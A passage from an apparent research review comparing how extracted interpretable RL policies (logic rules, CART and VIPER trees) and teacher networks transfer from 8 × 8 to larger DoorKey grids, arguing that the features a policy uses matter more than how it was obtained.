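| Teacher network | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 | 12,038 parameters |
| Logic rules | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 9 rules |
| CART, relational features | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 17 leaves |
| VIPER, relational features | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 14 leaves |
| CART, coordinates | 0 | 0.612 | 0 | 359 leaves |
| VIPER, coordinates | 0 | 0.505 | 0 | 387 leaves |

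Trees with the same features transferred about as well as logic rules, so the rules were not necessary for transfer. Coordinates transfer poorly because their meaning depends on grid size. A test such as "agent's column ≥ 5" picks out the right-hand side of an 8 × 8 grid but most of a 16 × 16 grid. The coordinate trees were already much worse than the others on the training size, although Garrido-Merchán's introduction describes them as matching the others at that size.

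As in the two-room world, a hand-written predicate searches for the path, and it works on a grid of any size. A person therefore wrote the part of the policy that is hardest to generalise.

The teacher networks transferred too, so the rules preserved an ability the networks already had. A coordinate tree is another example of a misleading student, because it suggests that the network memorised positions on the 8 × 8 grid. The network's returns on the other grids rule that out.

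### Language or route?

In DoorKey, every student came from extraction, and transfer ranged from none to near-perfect depending on the features the student used. In the Karel tasks, the programs and the networks all learned from reward, and the programs' advantage disappeared once a simple network had the same sensors. The evidence therefore favours the policy language, and in particular the features it provides, as the explanation for how well a policy transfers. Training conditions also matter, as the cautious reward in TORCS and the varied layouts in DistShift showed.

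None of these experiments compared extraction and direct learning in new conditions with the same language for both. The two routes might differ, since an extracted policy can inherit its teacher's shortcuts while a directly learned one has to find its own. DoorKey would be a good test because SYMPOL's trees can already learn the task from reward, with an average return of 0.959 in Marton and colleagues' experiments. A direct comparison would train SYMPOL on 8 × 8 grids with Garrido-Merchán's relational features, then run its trees on 16 × 16 grids alongside the extracted ones.
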